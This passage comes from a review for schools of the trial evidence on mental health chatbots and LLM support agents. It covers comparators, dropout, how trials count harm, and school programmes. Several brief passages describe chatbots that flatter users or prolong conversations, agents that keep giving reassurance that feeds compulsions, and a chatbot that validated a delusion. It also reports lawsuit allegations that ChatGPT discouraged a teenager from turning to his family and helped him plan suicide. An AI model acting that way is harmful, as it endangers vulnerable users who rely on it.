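| Anxiety | Waitlist or low-intensity | 4 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| Depression | ELIZA | 2 | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) |
| Anxiety | ELIZA | 2 | −0.19 (−0.94 to 0.56) |

The two trials against ELIZA, published in 2014 and 2018, both tested MYLO, a scripted chatbot that helps people think through a problem. The results slightly favored ELIZA, but the intervals include a large advantage for either program. The waitlist results look more reliable, although one trial of the LLM agent Kai, with 995 participants, probably receives much of the weight. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the waitlist and low-intensity comparisons and very low for ELIZA.

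These averages leave out the comparisons that would help a school most. Three of the ten main trials included both a waitlist or ebook and a stronger alternative: a general chatbot, a version that only chatted, or group therapy. Shao and colleagues could not pool any of the three stronger comparisons. Their evidence also comes from university students, so it does not cover most school pupils. The only minimum age they list, for one trial, is 17.

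Reviews of self-help apps show a similar pattern. Linardon and colleagues pooled 176 trials, of which 60 per cent used an inactive comparator such as a waitlist, 23 per cent a placebo app and 11 per cent usual care, according to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety* reports that apps had larger effects on depression against inactive comparators than against placebo apps or usual care. For anxiety, Simply Psychology describes this difference only in trials that mainly targeted anxiety. Eight comparisons with other active treatments found no significant difference in depression (effect size 0.08), but eight are too few to establish that apps work as well as those treatments. *Transdiagnostic-focused apps for depression and anxiety* (2025), which pooled 19 trials of apps aimed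 at both conditions, also found larger effects against a waitlist.

For children and adolescents, Dülsen and Baumeister found too few trials with active comparators to tell whether the same pattern holds.

Reviews also differ in what they count as an "active" control. Shao and colleagues class an ebook as low-intensity, and Im and Woo call the ebook in the Woebot trial an information-only control. *Mobile apps to reduce depressive symptoms and alcohol use in youth* counts the same ebook as an active control. It combines the Woebot trial with one other and reports an effect of 0.59 against "active controls". A school would be wrong to take this to mean that Woebot had beaten another app or a counsellor.

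### When a waitlist is a fair comparison

Defenders of the waitlist reasonably reply that weekly therapy is not a realistic alternative for a school with one counsellor for several hundred students. If those students would otherwise get nothing, the school is paying for any improvement over nothing, including the part that comes from expectation or attention. Recruiting participants is also easier because everyone in a waitlist trial eventually gets the product. And there is little reason to put an agent through a more demanding test if it cannot beat a waitlist.

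Many students already take their worries to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the assumption that they would otherwise get nothing is weak. Suppose students improve by 4 points with the agent. Without it, half would use a general chatbot and improve by 3 points, and the other half would do nothing and improve by 1. The average improvement without the agent is 2 points, so the agent adds 2 points, an effect size of 0.4. A trial needs about 98 students per group to detect that. If nearly all the students would otherwise use a general chatbot, the agent adds only about 1 point, an effect size of about 0.2.

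In a trial run today, people on the waitlist can also use ChatGPT, so the result may already reflect some of that use. Waitlist trials from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can't reflect it, so their effects probably overstate what an equally good product would add now. XiaoE beat a general chatbot in a 2022 trial, but that chatbot was much weaker than the ones students have now.

Researchers can deal with this by letting the comparison group continue as usual and recording which chatbots its members use. Testing whether the specialised agent is better than a general one requires a separate, direct comparison, like the one trial that has compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. A school might still prefer an agent that relieves symptoms no better than ChatGPT if the agent also alerts staff when a student is in danger.

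## Dropout and low use

Sample-size formulas give the number of people who must complete the trial, but many participants don't. Some drop out, which means they stop answering the researchers' questionnaires. Others stop using the product or never start. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) separates these two problems because a student who abandons an agent after two days may still fill in the final questionnaire, and one who chats with it every night may not.

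Eysenbach's examples include MoodGYM, an online depression course. About 75 per cent of trial participants given MoodGYM were still answering questionnaires after six weeks, but only 22.5 per cent completed all five modules. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* (Kerber, Beintner and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse problem with MindDoc, a German self-help app that addresses several common conditions at once (hence "transdiagnostic"). People who downloaded MindDoc used it on an average of 38 of the first 56 days, but 42 per cent of the group offered it did not answer the eight-week questionnaires.

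### People who stop answering

In the 169 app trials that Kraiss and colleagues analysed, an average of 28.0 per cent of participants given an app dropped out, against 23.7 per cent in the comparison groups. The trials lasted about six weeks on average. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 chatbot trials published up to June 2022, before LLM agents. In the chatbot groups, 18 per cent dropped out of trials lasting up to eight weeks and 27 per cent dropped out of longer ones. In the longer trials, people given a chatbot were clearly more likely to drop out than people in the comparison group.

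These averages may be too low, because researchers may not publish a trial that lost most of its participants. *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020) pooled 18 trials with 3,336 adults and found a dropout rate of 26.2 per cent, which rose to 47.8 per cent after a correction for publication bias. The correction, called trim-and-fill, adds hypothetical trials to balance a lopsided pattern in the published results, so the higher figure is a rough guess. Larger trials in this review had higher dropout rates, perhaps because their staff had less contact with each participant, and such a difference can produce a lopsided pattern even when no trials are missing.

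Dropout appears to be much lower when users have human contact. In the same review, it was about 12 per cent where a real person gave feedback and 34 per cent where nobody did, according to MobiHealthNews' *Meta-analysis finds high dropout rates for studies on depression apps*. Jabir and colleagues also found more dropout from chatbots without human support.

Evidence on minors is scarce. *Factors Influencing Adherence to Digital Lifestyle Interventions for Adolescents* reports a pooled dropout rate of about 17 per cent. However, that figure is for lifestyle programmes, and the rates varied so much that the average predicts little about any one trial. Schools may find it easier than online researchers to reach participants again, since they see their students most days.

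### People who stop using the product

Outside trials, most people who install a mental health app soon stop opening it. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used data on 93 popular Android apps from a company that tracks app traffic. For the median app, 3.9 per cent of users opened it on day 15 and 3.3 per cent on day 30. These figures count only people who opened the app on that day, so they miss most people who use an app once a week, but they are still far below what trials usually report. MoodGYM shows the same gap. On its open website, 97 of 19,607 visitors (0.5 per cent) completed all five modules.

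Early evidence is not encouraging on whether an agent that generates its replies can hold people's interest better than a fixed course. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed adults aged 18 to 65 who signed up for Clare, an LLM agent that users can text or call. They tested a Llama-based version from late 2023 and early 2024. Of 348 active users, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week analysis. Use peaked in the first week, at about ten messages and two calls per person.

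Those criteria required people both to use Clare and to complete questionnaires, so the fall from 348 to 21 reflects both low use and dropout. Users had to complete only three interactions over the eight weeks, besides an introductory call. The analysis also left out anyone who reported suicidal thoughts. Results from the remaining 21 therefore provide little evidence of how Clare affected the people who signed up, and even less for those a school would worry about most.

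### When leavers differ from stayers

Suppose a school gives an agent to 100 students and a leaflet to another 100, and neither has any effect. In each group, 50 students improve by 4 points on a depression scale and 50 stay the same, so both groups improve by 2 points on average. Then 30 of the unimproved students in the agent group skip the final questionnaire because they are frustrated that the agent didn't help. The 70 who answer have improved by an average of 200 / 70, or about 2.9 points. With a standard deviation of 5, the ineffective agent appears to have an effect size of 0.17 relative to the leaflet.

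If 30 unimproved students had also left the leaflet group, both averages would be too high but the gap between them would be correct. Even with equal dropout rates, the gap can still be wrong if different kinds of students leave each group.

Researchers can make the problem worse by excluding light users from the analysis. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* describes a study by Suganuma and colleagues that began with 559 people in the chatbot group and 2,109 in the comparison group. Dropout reduced these to 427 and 263. The researchers then excluded 236 of the remaining chatbot users because they had completed fewer than 15 days. The final analysis compared the most persistent third of the original chatbot group with an eighth of the original comparison group.

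People who drop out of trials are often more unwell to begin with. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 51 of 285 participants had left by the one-month follow-up, significantly more of them from the chatbot group. Those who left had an average starting score of 11.2 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, compared with 7.3 among those who stayed. The researchers did not ask participants why they left.

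*Wish You Were Here* (Karin, Dear and colleagues, 2018) used data from 820 Australian adults in three trials of online CBT. At the end of treatment, 138 of them did not answer the questionnaires, but the researchers reached 55 of these at the three-month follow-up. Those 55 had an average PHQ-9 depression score of 8.1, whereas a statistical model based on the assumption that they resembled the other participants predicted 5.9. That error of about 2 points is as large as the average benefit that Feng and colleagues found for chatbots. The other 83 never answered and may have been doing better or worse.

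Trials may also understate how many people are missing after treatment in ordinary services. About 17 per cent of participants were missing in the three Australian trials. *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021) reports a figure of 36 per cent among 6,701 routine-care patients.

### What statistical methods can repair

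Intention-to-treat analysis handles low use well if people who stop using the product still answer the questionnaires. If an agent helps its users by 0.5 standard deviations but only 40 of 100 students use it, the effect across the whole group is 0.2 standard deviations, which is the figure a school needs. *Attrition Revisited* notes that low use makes a trial underestimate what a product could do for people who keep using it.

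The same analysis cannot supply a score that a student never gave, so researchers have to estimate it, which they call imputation. Eysenbach recommended assuming that people who dropped out had not improved. In Karin's data, this seemingly cautious assumption gave the recontacted people an average of 13.8, far above their actual 8.1. When two groups are compared, such an error can favour either one, depending on which lost more people and how those people actually did.

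Multiple imputation predicts each missing score from the scores of people with similar recorded characteristics. It repeats this many times with some random variation, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty in the predictions. Karin and colleagues tested the principle behind this method, though not the exact method. When their model accounted for each person's starting depression score and number of completed lessons, it predicted an average score of 7.5, only 8 per cent below the actual figure. A good record of use can therefore help correct for dropout, although a waitlist group has no use to record.

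All such predictions assume that people who leave fare like people who stay and have similar records. The trial's data cannot confirm this, since a student who stopped answering because of a crisis may have the same record as one who lost their phone. An analysis labelled "intention-to-treat" can therefore still be biased. Kraiss and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the app trials reported an intention-to-treat analysis, but they rated only 47 per cent of the trials at low risk of bias from dropout.

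### The missing users in the MindDoc trial

The MindDoc trial shows how much dropout can affect a trial's results. Kerber and colleagues randomised 1,045 adults in Germany, aged 18 to 77, with mild to moderate symptoms. They excluded people with severe symptoms or acute suicidal thoughts. One group of 523 got MindDoc, an app that tracks users' moods and offers CBT lessons and exercises. The other 522 continued with their usual care and could have the app after six months. One of the four authors was affiliated with MindDoc's maker. The trial tested the 2020–21 version, which may differ from the one now on sale.

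After eight weeks, the MindDoc group had lower depression scores than the controls (effect size 0.34), but after six months the difference had almost disappeared (0.04). Only 211 of the 523 app users and 307 of the 522 controls gave follow-up data at six months. Kerber and colleagues suggest that the controls had more reason to answer, because they received the app only after completing the last questionnaire.

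Among the people with data, 19 app users (9.0 per cent) and 31 controls (10.1 per cent) had deteriorated, defined as a rise in PHQ-9 score greater than the smallest change that matters clinically. These rates exclude 312 app users and 215 controls whose data were missing. The table shows what the rates for the full groups would be under different assumptions about them.

| Assumption about the missing people | MindDoc | Usual care | Difference in percentage points |
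|---|---|---|---|
| All missing app users deteriorated, no missing controls did | 63% | 6% | 57 more with MindDoc |
| No missing app users deteriorated, all missing controls did | 4% | 47% | 43 fewer with MindDoc |
| 20% of missing app users deteriorated, 5% of missing controls did | 16% | 8% | 8 more with MindDoc |
| 5% of missing app users deteriorated, 20% of missing controls did | 7% | 14% | 8 fewer with MindDoc |
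| Same rate as people in their group who answered | 9% | 10% | 1 fewer with MindDoc |
| Twice the rate of people in their group who answered | 14% | 14% | About equal |

The first row comes from (19 + 312) / 523 and 31 / 522, and the second from 19 / 523 and (31 + 215) / 522. The distance between the two extreme differences always equals the sum of the two groups' missing shares, here 60 + 41, about 101 percentage points. If only 5 per cent of each group had been missing, the distance would have been 10 points.

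Neither extreme is believable. Among those who answered at eight weeks, 7.9 per cent of app users had deteriorated, compared with 13 per cent of controls, and people who later left had started with similar symptoms to those who stayed, so it would be strange if all 312 missing app users had got worse. But MindDoc's small advantage disappears even if leavers in both groups deteriorated at only twice the rate of stayers, because more of its users are missing. Chance adds further uncertainty of roughly 5 percentage points either way, even if the people who answered are typical.

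The trial therefore found no sign that MindDoc made people worse, but it cannot rule out a moderate increase in deterioration. Its data on suicidal thoughts have the same gap. Of the app users with data, 22.7 per cent reported such thoughts, against 24.4 per cent of the controls.

For average scores, Kerber and colleagues narrowed the range with a method called Lee bounds. It assumes that being offered the app didn't make some people more likely to answer and others less likely. Researchers remove the best scores from the group that answered more often until both groups have the same response rate, then compare the averages. They repeat the comparison with the worst scores removed instead. After eight weeks, the bounds put MindDoc's advantage on the PHQ-9 between 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the short-term benefit seems fairly well supported. After six months, the range included zero.

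### Heavy use is not always a good sign

Although developers often present frequent use as evidence that people find a product helpful, Christensen and Mackinnon (2006) argue in *The Law of Attrition Revisited* that a short visit may be all some people need. They write that many young people do not recognise "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety. One of five modules may give such a person a name for the problem, and they may never have meant to complete the rest.

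Karin's data only partly support the idea that people leave early because they have recovered. Depression scores fell by about 21 per cent among people who completed a single lesson and 49 per cent among those who completed all five, so early leavers as a group had not simply recovered sooner. Yet the average score of the 55 recontacted people also fell considerably, from 13.7 to 8.1, and some of them may have left because they felt better. The larger improvement among people who completed all five lessons does not prove that more lessons cause more improvement, because people who are already improving may find it easier to continue.

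Continued use is just as hard to interpret. A student may talk to an agent every night because it helps, or because they have come to depend on it and no longer call a friend. An agent that flatters its users or prolongs conversations could score very well on time spent. Changes in what people do can also be hard to see in total use. MindDoc users opened about 16 exercises in the first eight weeks but fewer than 4 more in the following four months, though they kept answering its mood questions.

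To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare use with symptoms, sleep and contact with other people. They could also adapt a design that Eysenbach proposed, in which researchers wait until a group of regular users has formed and then randomly withdraw the product from half of them. Eysenbach meant it to measure benefit and warned that it doesn't suit products that teach lasting skills. But withdrawing a support agent could help show whether students have learned such skills. Those who have learned to cope should manage fairly well without it, while a sharp decline would suggest dependence, or at least a continuing need for support. A trial with minors would have to offer human help before taking the agent away.

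### What a trial should report

Published trials often omit basic figures on use. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that 9 of 23 studies did not report how much of the programme participants completed. Lipschitz (2022) proposed a five-part minimum standard for reporting engagement. A school reading a trial of a support agent should be able to find at least the following.

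- A flow diagram that follows everyone from invitation to final analysis, separately for each group. Readers can then see losses like those in the Wysa waiting-list trial, where 30 of 76 participants had gone before the final measurement.
- Use in each week, as a share of everyone randomised. MindDoc's average of 38 days covers only the 423 people who downloaded it. If the other 100 never used it, the average for the whole group was 31 days.
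- Reasons for leaving, with separate answers for leaving the study and abandoning the product. "I felt better", "it was boring" and "it upset me" have very different implications.
- Outcomes for people who stopped using the product, which researchers can collect only if the questionnaires don't depend on opening it.

Researchers can also try much harder to reach some of the missing participants. Kerber's team relied on email, with one reminder and a voucher raffle, because participants were anonymous. The Australian trials added telephone calls from a clinician and got answers from 83 per cent of participants after treatment. A team that cannot call everyone can call a random sample. Suppose Kerber's team had reached 60 of the 312 missing app users, chosen at random, and found that 6 had deteriorated. The rate among all 312 would then probably lie between about 5 and 20 per cent, which would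 rule out the 63 per cent in the table. The team would have to reach nearly everyone in its random sample, since otherwise the sample would have the same dropout problem as the trial.

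## Adverse events and how trials count harm

Researchers learn only what their questions cover, even if they reach every missing participant. A student whose depression score has improved may have had a first panic attack during the trial, or put off seeing a counsellor because they had the agent to talk to. Whether researchers count either as harm depends on the definitions they choose before the trial starts.

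### What counts as harm

An adverse event is any unwanted health event during a trial, whether or not the product caused it. The definition is broad because researchers often can't tell at the time what caused an event. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial with socially anxious university students, the most common adverse events were fevers and colds. An adverse event is serious if it is life-threatening, if it causes death, a hospital stay, disability or a birth defect, or if researchers judge it medically important for another reason.

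These categories come from drug trials and fit conversation badly. Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, put a list of proposals to a panel of specialists in digital mental health, 18 of whom completed the final round. All 18 wanted "serious" to include serious effects on mood, behaviour and functioning. They also agreed that an increase in intentional self-harm should count even if the person doesn't go to hospital. Sixteen would count any harm lasting longer than six months. The panel split over briefer events, and half rejected classing a panic attack as serious when the product triggers it.

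Deterioration is a worsening of a person's symptom score larger than measurement error would explain. Taher and colleagues cite a rate of 3 to 10 per cent among psychotherapy patients, so a large trial in which nobody deteriorated would be surprising. The rate depends heavily on how much worsening is required to count. After eight weeks of the MindDoc trial, Kerber and colleagues found that 27.6 per cent of app users and 44.4 per cent of controls had worsened by some amount. In each group, this was more than three times the share whose worsening was clinically important.

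A trial's main questionnaire can easily miss symptoms that a participant did not have before the trial. The PHQ-9, for example, has no question about compulsions or restricting food to lose weight.

A product can also do harm by delaying better care. If a student with an eating disorder spends a term talking to an agent that doesn't help, the conversations may be harmless, but the student has lost a term of treatment. Researchers can look for such delays by recording when people in each group first see a counsellor or doctor.

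Distress alone is a poor sign of harm. A shy student who practises speaking in class will probably feel worse before feeling better, and 16 of the 18 specialists agreed that such short-term distress is part of therapy. Most of them still wanted researchers to monitor it, since some people do not recover quickly.

### What trials publish

In *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023), Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues examined 23 completed trials from an international registry. Sixteen of the trials enrolled only adults, four accepted people from about 16, and three were for under-18s. Nine trials defined an adverse event. Sixteen mentioned adverse events in their publications, including all seven trials open to under-18s, but only six reported that any had happened. Seven reported none, and two described adverse events as "not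 applicable". The review included only trials with a published protocol, which tend to be more rigorous, so reporting across all trials is probably worse.

Of the 17 trials of online programmes for children and adolescents that Dülsen and Baumeister reviewed, six gave details of negative effects beyond dropout and failure to improve. Only three, all for depression, gave deterioration rates. In two of these, about 8 per cent of the comparison group had deteriorated, compared with none of the programme group in one trial and 3 per cent in the other. In the third, nobody who answered had deteriorated. When researchers counted missing participants as having deteriorated, the programme groups' rates in two of the trials rose to 11 and 12 per cent. These results are mildly reassuring, but in all three trials the teenagers had a weekly chat session with a human, who could notice trouble, and a student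 using an agent alone would not have that protection.

Most studies in which people regularly record their mood, as many support agents ask students to do, also fail to report whether adverse events occurred. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 such studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder, all but one of them in adults. Fifteen reported adverse events, two stated that there were none, and the other 60 did not say. Three of the 77 used a validated measure of adverse events.

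Adverse event reporting in trials of mental health apps may be improving slowly. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, found minimal evidence that the trials had improved overall since 2011. Adverse event reporting was one of the few areas with some progress, according to Social Care Today's *Better studies of mental health apps needed* (2025).

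### When nobody asks

A trial can report that "no adverse events occurred" whether its staff questioned every participant each week or only gave participants an email address to report problems. Suppose an agent seriously upsets 5 in every 100 users, and one in ten of those would tell the researchers without being asked. If a trial with 100 users relies on unprompted reports, there is a 61 per cent chance that the researchers hear of no cases. If they ask everyone and get honest answers, that chance is 0.6 per cent.

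A product can look more harmful because its trial recorded adverse events more carefully. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* lists several trials that reported no adverse events, alongside one by Enander and colleagues with detailed records. In that trial, 32 per cent of people given an online programme for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with one's appearance, had mild adverse events such as increased anxiety, compared with 13 per cent of those given supportive therapy. The events had subsided within three months for all but four people. The programme asked people to face situations they feared, so some extra anxiety was to be expected. A buyer who picked the product with the fewest reported adverse events would reject this programme in favour of products whose makers may never have checked for harm.

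Regular contact with a person also helps researchers learn of adverse events. Gómez Bergin and colleagues describe a trial of an app to prevent relapse in schizophrenia, in which a support worker telephoned participants every two weeks. The team recorded 13 adverse events related to the app, one of them serious. The reviewers also found trials that reported no adverse events but listed events that met the definition, some of them serious, as reasons for dropout.

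Researchers need to ask the comparison group the same questions about negative effects as the treatment group. Nordh and colleagues used part of the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which measures unwanted effects of psychological treatment, in their trial of online therapy for social anxiety in patients aged 10 to 17. In the therapy group, 39 per cent reported at least one negative effect, including disturbed sleep, more anxiety and conflict with parents, but so did 29 per cent of the comparison group. With about 50 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. In three other trials in Dülsen and Baumeister's review, researchers put an open question about negative effects only to the young people who had received the programme, so nobody knows how the comparison groups would have answered.

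### What zero events can rule out

Even when researchers ask everyone, a small trial can miss a rare harm. If a harm affects a proportion p of users, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a trial records no cases of a given harm, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of users. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero cases among 100 users are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, or 180 cases if all the students in a district of 6,000 used the agent. In a trial as small as the first test of Woebot, with 34 users, the limit is about 9 per cent. To bring it down to 1 in 1,000, researchers need 3,000 users with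 no cases.

Here n is the number of people who answered. If 40 of 100 users drop out, the limit rises to 3 / 60, or 5 per cent, and even that assumes those who dropped out fared like the rest.

Most of the events that schools fear also happen to students who have no agent, so researchers have to compare two rates. For groups of equal size, the number needed is approximately:

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

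The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which again gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose 1 per cent of students would need hospital treatment for self-harm during the trial without the agent, and the agent doubles this to 2 per cent. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 students in each group. If the rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the trial needs about 23,500 in each group. No ordinary trial of a support agent will be that large, so a school can learn about such harms only from monitoring after release, when it is difficult to work out what caused them.

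### Two school programmes that did not help

Trials can detect harms that are more common, as research on mental health lessons for whole classes shows. The lessons taught skills that many self-help products also teach, though without chatbots, and were given to all pupils, whether or not they had a problem.

WISE Teens is a course based on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. Pupils in Sydney took it in eight weekly lessons of about 50 minutes, MDedge reports. *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (2023) compares 563 pupils who took the course with 508 who had their usual classes. The pupils' average age was 13.5. Straight after the course, the WISE Teens pupils had worse depression scores (effect size 0.22) and anxiety scores (0.28) than the others.

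According to PsyPost's *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs*, depression worsened significantly in 13 per cent of pupils who took the WISE Teens course and 7 per cent of those who did not. If the course caused the difference, it harmed about one pupil in 17. Most differences between the groups had faded six months later, but the WISE Teens pupils still reported poorer relationships with their parents.

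The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Pupils who practised more at home generally did better, but pupils who were coping well may have found it easier to practise. A randomised trial would need only about 390 pupils per group to detect a rise from 7 to 13 per cent in the share of pupils who deteriorate, or more if it randomised whole classes.

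The British MYRIAD trial was randomised and much larger. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 84 schools with 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14. In half the schools, teachers gave ten lessons in mindfulness, which trains people to notice their thoughts, feelings and bodily sensations. The other schools continued their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the two groups differed by 0.02 standard deviations or less in depression risk, emotional and behavioural difficulties, and well-being. The confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 0.07 in either direction, which is good evidence that the lessons made no important difference on average.

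The mindfulness pupils did slightly worse on five of the 28 secondary outcomes. They reported more hyperactivity and inattention at both follow-ups. They also had more symptoms of panic and compulsions and weaker mindfulness skills just after the course, and their teachers reported more emotional symptoms a year later. The researchers made 62 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about three significant differences. Chance explains less well why all six significant differences were in the direction of harm, although the outcomes overlap and so tend to change together.

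The trial also shows that an adverse event count can reveal little about harm. Kuyken and colleagues recorded two serious adverse events, a terminal illness and a death from natural causes, both in teachers, and reported no adverse events related to the lessons. Yet 774 of the 6,598 pupils who answered a question on self-harm at the one-year follow-up said they had harmed themselves. The team treated self-harm as an outcome and compared it between groups, which was far more informative. The rate was 11.6 per cent in the mindfulness schools and 11.9 per cent in the others, so there was no sign that the lessons increased self-harm.

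Because pupils at the same school resemble each other, those 6,598 answers give about as much information on self-harm as 3,400 from unrelated pupils would. The same adjustment would raise the 2,300 students per group in the earlier example to nearly 4,500 in a trial that randomised schools of this size.

### Why lessons might make pupils worse

Kuyken and colleagues suggest that asking pupils to notice unpleasant thoughts may aggravate some pupils' difficulties. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, add that identical lessons may not suit pupils who need individual help. Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews (2025), in *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions*, leave open the possibility that the lessons change how pupils report their symptoms. A pupil who has learned to recognise anxiety may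 report more symptoms without feeling worse.

Teachers' ratings offer a partial check, since they don't depend on how pupils describe themselves. In MYRIAD, teachers also reported slightly more emotional symptoms in the mindfulness group. But the teachers knew which schools had the lessons, and the researchers had ratings for only about half of the pupils.

Jones and colleagues found that the MYRIAD differences had disappeared by the two-year follow-up, although the pandemic delayed that follow-up and only 42 per cent of the larger of two cohorts took part.

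Guzman-Holst, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping review*, searched for negative outcomes in trials of school group programmes based on CBT or mindfulness. About 9 per cent of the trials reported at least one. *Debate*, a commentary that draws on the same review, reports that the share was a third among trials at low risk of bias. Weaker trials may fail to detect or report harm, but better trials may also measure more outcomes and so be more likely to find a negative one. About half of the negative outcomes appeared only in subgroups, such as younger pupils, poorer pupils, and pupils who already had mental health problems. Subgroup results are often due to chance, but pupils who already have problems are the ones a school most hopes to reach.

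Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues (2023) defend universal programmes in a reply to *Do no harm*, an article about the programmes' risks. They note that most young people with mental illness get no treatment, and that school programmes can help where specialists are scarce. This is a good argument for a programme that works, but a weak one for a programme like the MYRIAD lessons, which had no average benefit to set against a possible small harm.

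The implications for support agents depend on which explanation is right. If the problem is that identical lessons suit some pupils badly, an agent that adapts to each student could do better than a class. If attention to distress makes some people worse, an agent that asks every evening how a student feels could do more harm than ten lessons. In the mood-monitoring studies, about 2 per cent of participants reported a worse mood, but Astill Wright and colleagues could not establish whether monitoring was the cause.

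### Harms particular to conversation

Unlike an exercise or lesson plan, an agent can also agree with a student, and it is available all night. A student may become dependent on it, unable to calm down or make a decision without it. Even a product that doesn't converse can have a mild version of this effect. In *USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for working adults with poor sleep, the negative effects users reported included relying on the app to fall asleep when they didn't need it.

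Reassurance can reinforce compulsions. A student with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether a passing thought means that they are dangerous. A kind answer brings relief for a few minutes, but the doubt returns, and the relief makes the student more likely to ask again. Therapists teach patients and families to break this cycle by withholding reassurance. An agent will keep giving it long after a friend would have tired of the question.

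Agreeing with a student who is losing touch with reality is also dangerous. An agent that validates the student's feelings may also validate the belief behind them, such as that classmates are sending coded messages. Finally, time with an agent can replace time with friends, family or a counsellor.

Researchers already have instruments that could detect these harms, although they developed most of them for other purposes.

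| Harm | What could measure it | Main evidence on chatbots so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Questionnaires on emotional dependence; dependency questions in the Negative Effects Questionnaire | Trial data from adults |
| Reassurance that feeds compulsions | Children's Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale, a clinician's interview; repeated questions in chat records | Accounts from patients and therapists |
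| Validation of delusions | Prodromal Questionnaire, a screen for early signs of psychosis, followed by an interview | Case reports and lawsuits |
| Displacement of people | UCLA Loneliness Scale; diaries of time with others; visits to a counsellor | Trial data from adults |

The trial data in the table come mainly from a 2025 experiment in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomised 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Every participant had the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether having one made people lonelier.

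A general question about side effects is likely to miss all four harms, because the student may experience them as help. A student who gets reassurance from the agent forty times a day may rate it highly, and one who believes a delusion will not report it as a symptom. Researchers therefore also need to ask parents or clinicians and read some of the conversations.

Case reports can supply some of that detail. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat records showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but relapsed after she stopped taking it and went back to using chatbots heavily. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can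 contribute to psychosis, so nobody can tell whether she would have become ill without the chatbot.

Lawsuits are harder to interpret because each side selects its evidence. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards.

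ChatGPT is a general chatbot whose instructions differ from a support agent's, and it has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever it writes. A single death therefore doesn't show how often such failures happen, or whether the product raises or lowers the risk overall. But if the allegations are accurate, the failure developed over months of conversation, and most trials of mental health chatbots have lasted no longer than eight weeks.

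## Randomised trials of LLM agents

Only three of the 31 chatbot trials that Feng and colleagues pooled in 2025 tested a chatbot that generated its own replies. Larger trials have appeared since, and three of them compare an LLM agent with the alternatives a school would consider: no help, group therapy and ChatGPT. All three enrolled only adults. In the table, "benefit" is how many points better the agent's users did on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than people who got no help.

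| Agent | Participants | Comparators | Length | Benefit | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinical-level symptoms | Waitlist | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks of optional use | 3.5 | Staff read every reply afterwards |
| ChatMind | 147 adults aged 20 to 74 | ChatGPT; no intervention | 3 weeks | 2.7 | Automatic referral to helplines |
| Kai | 995 students aged 18 to 35 | Group therapy; waitlist | 12 weeks, with a follow-up 3 months later | 2.0 | Clinicians reviewed flagged chats |

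### Therabot and the staff behind it

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot by fine-tuning an LLM on mental health conversations selected by experts. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reviews a trial in which Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot to 106 adults and put 104 on a waitlist. The participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many met more than one of these criteria. For four weeks, the app prompted users daily to chat, and for the next four they could keep using it without prompts.

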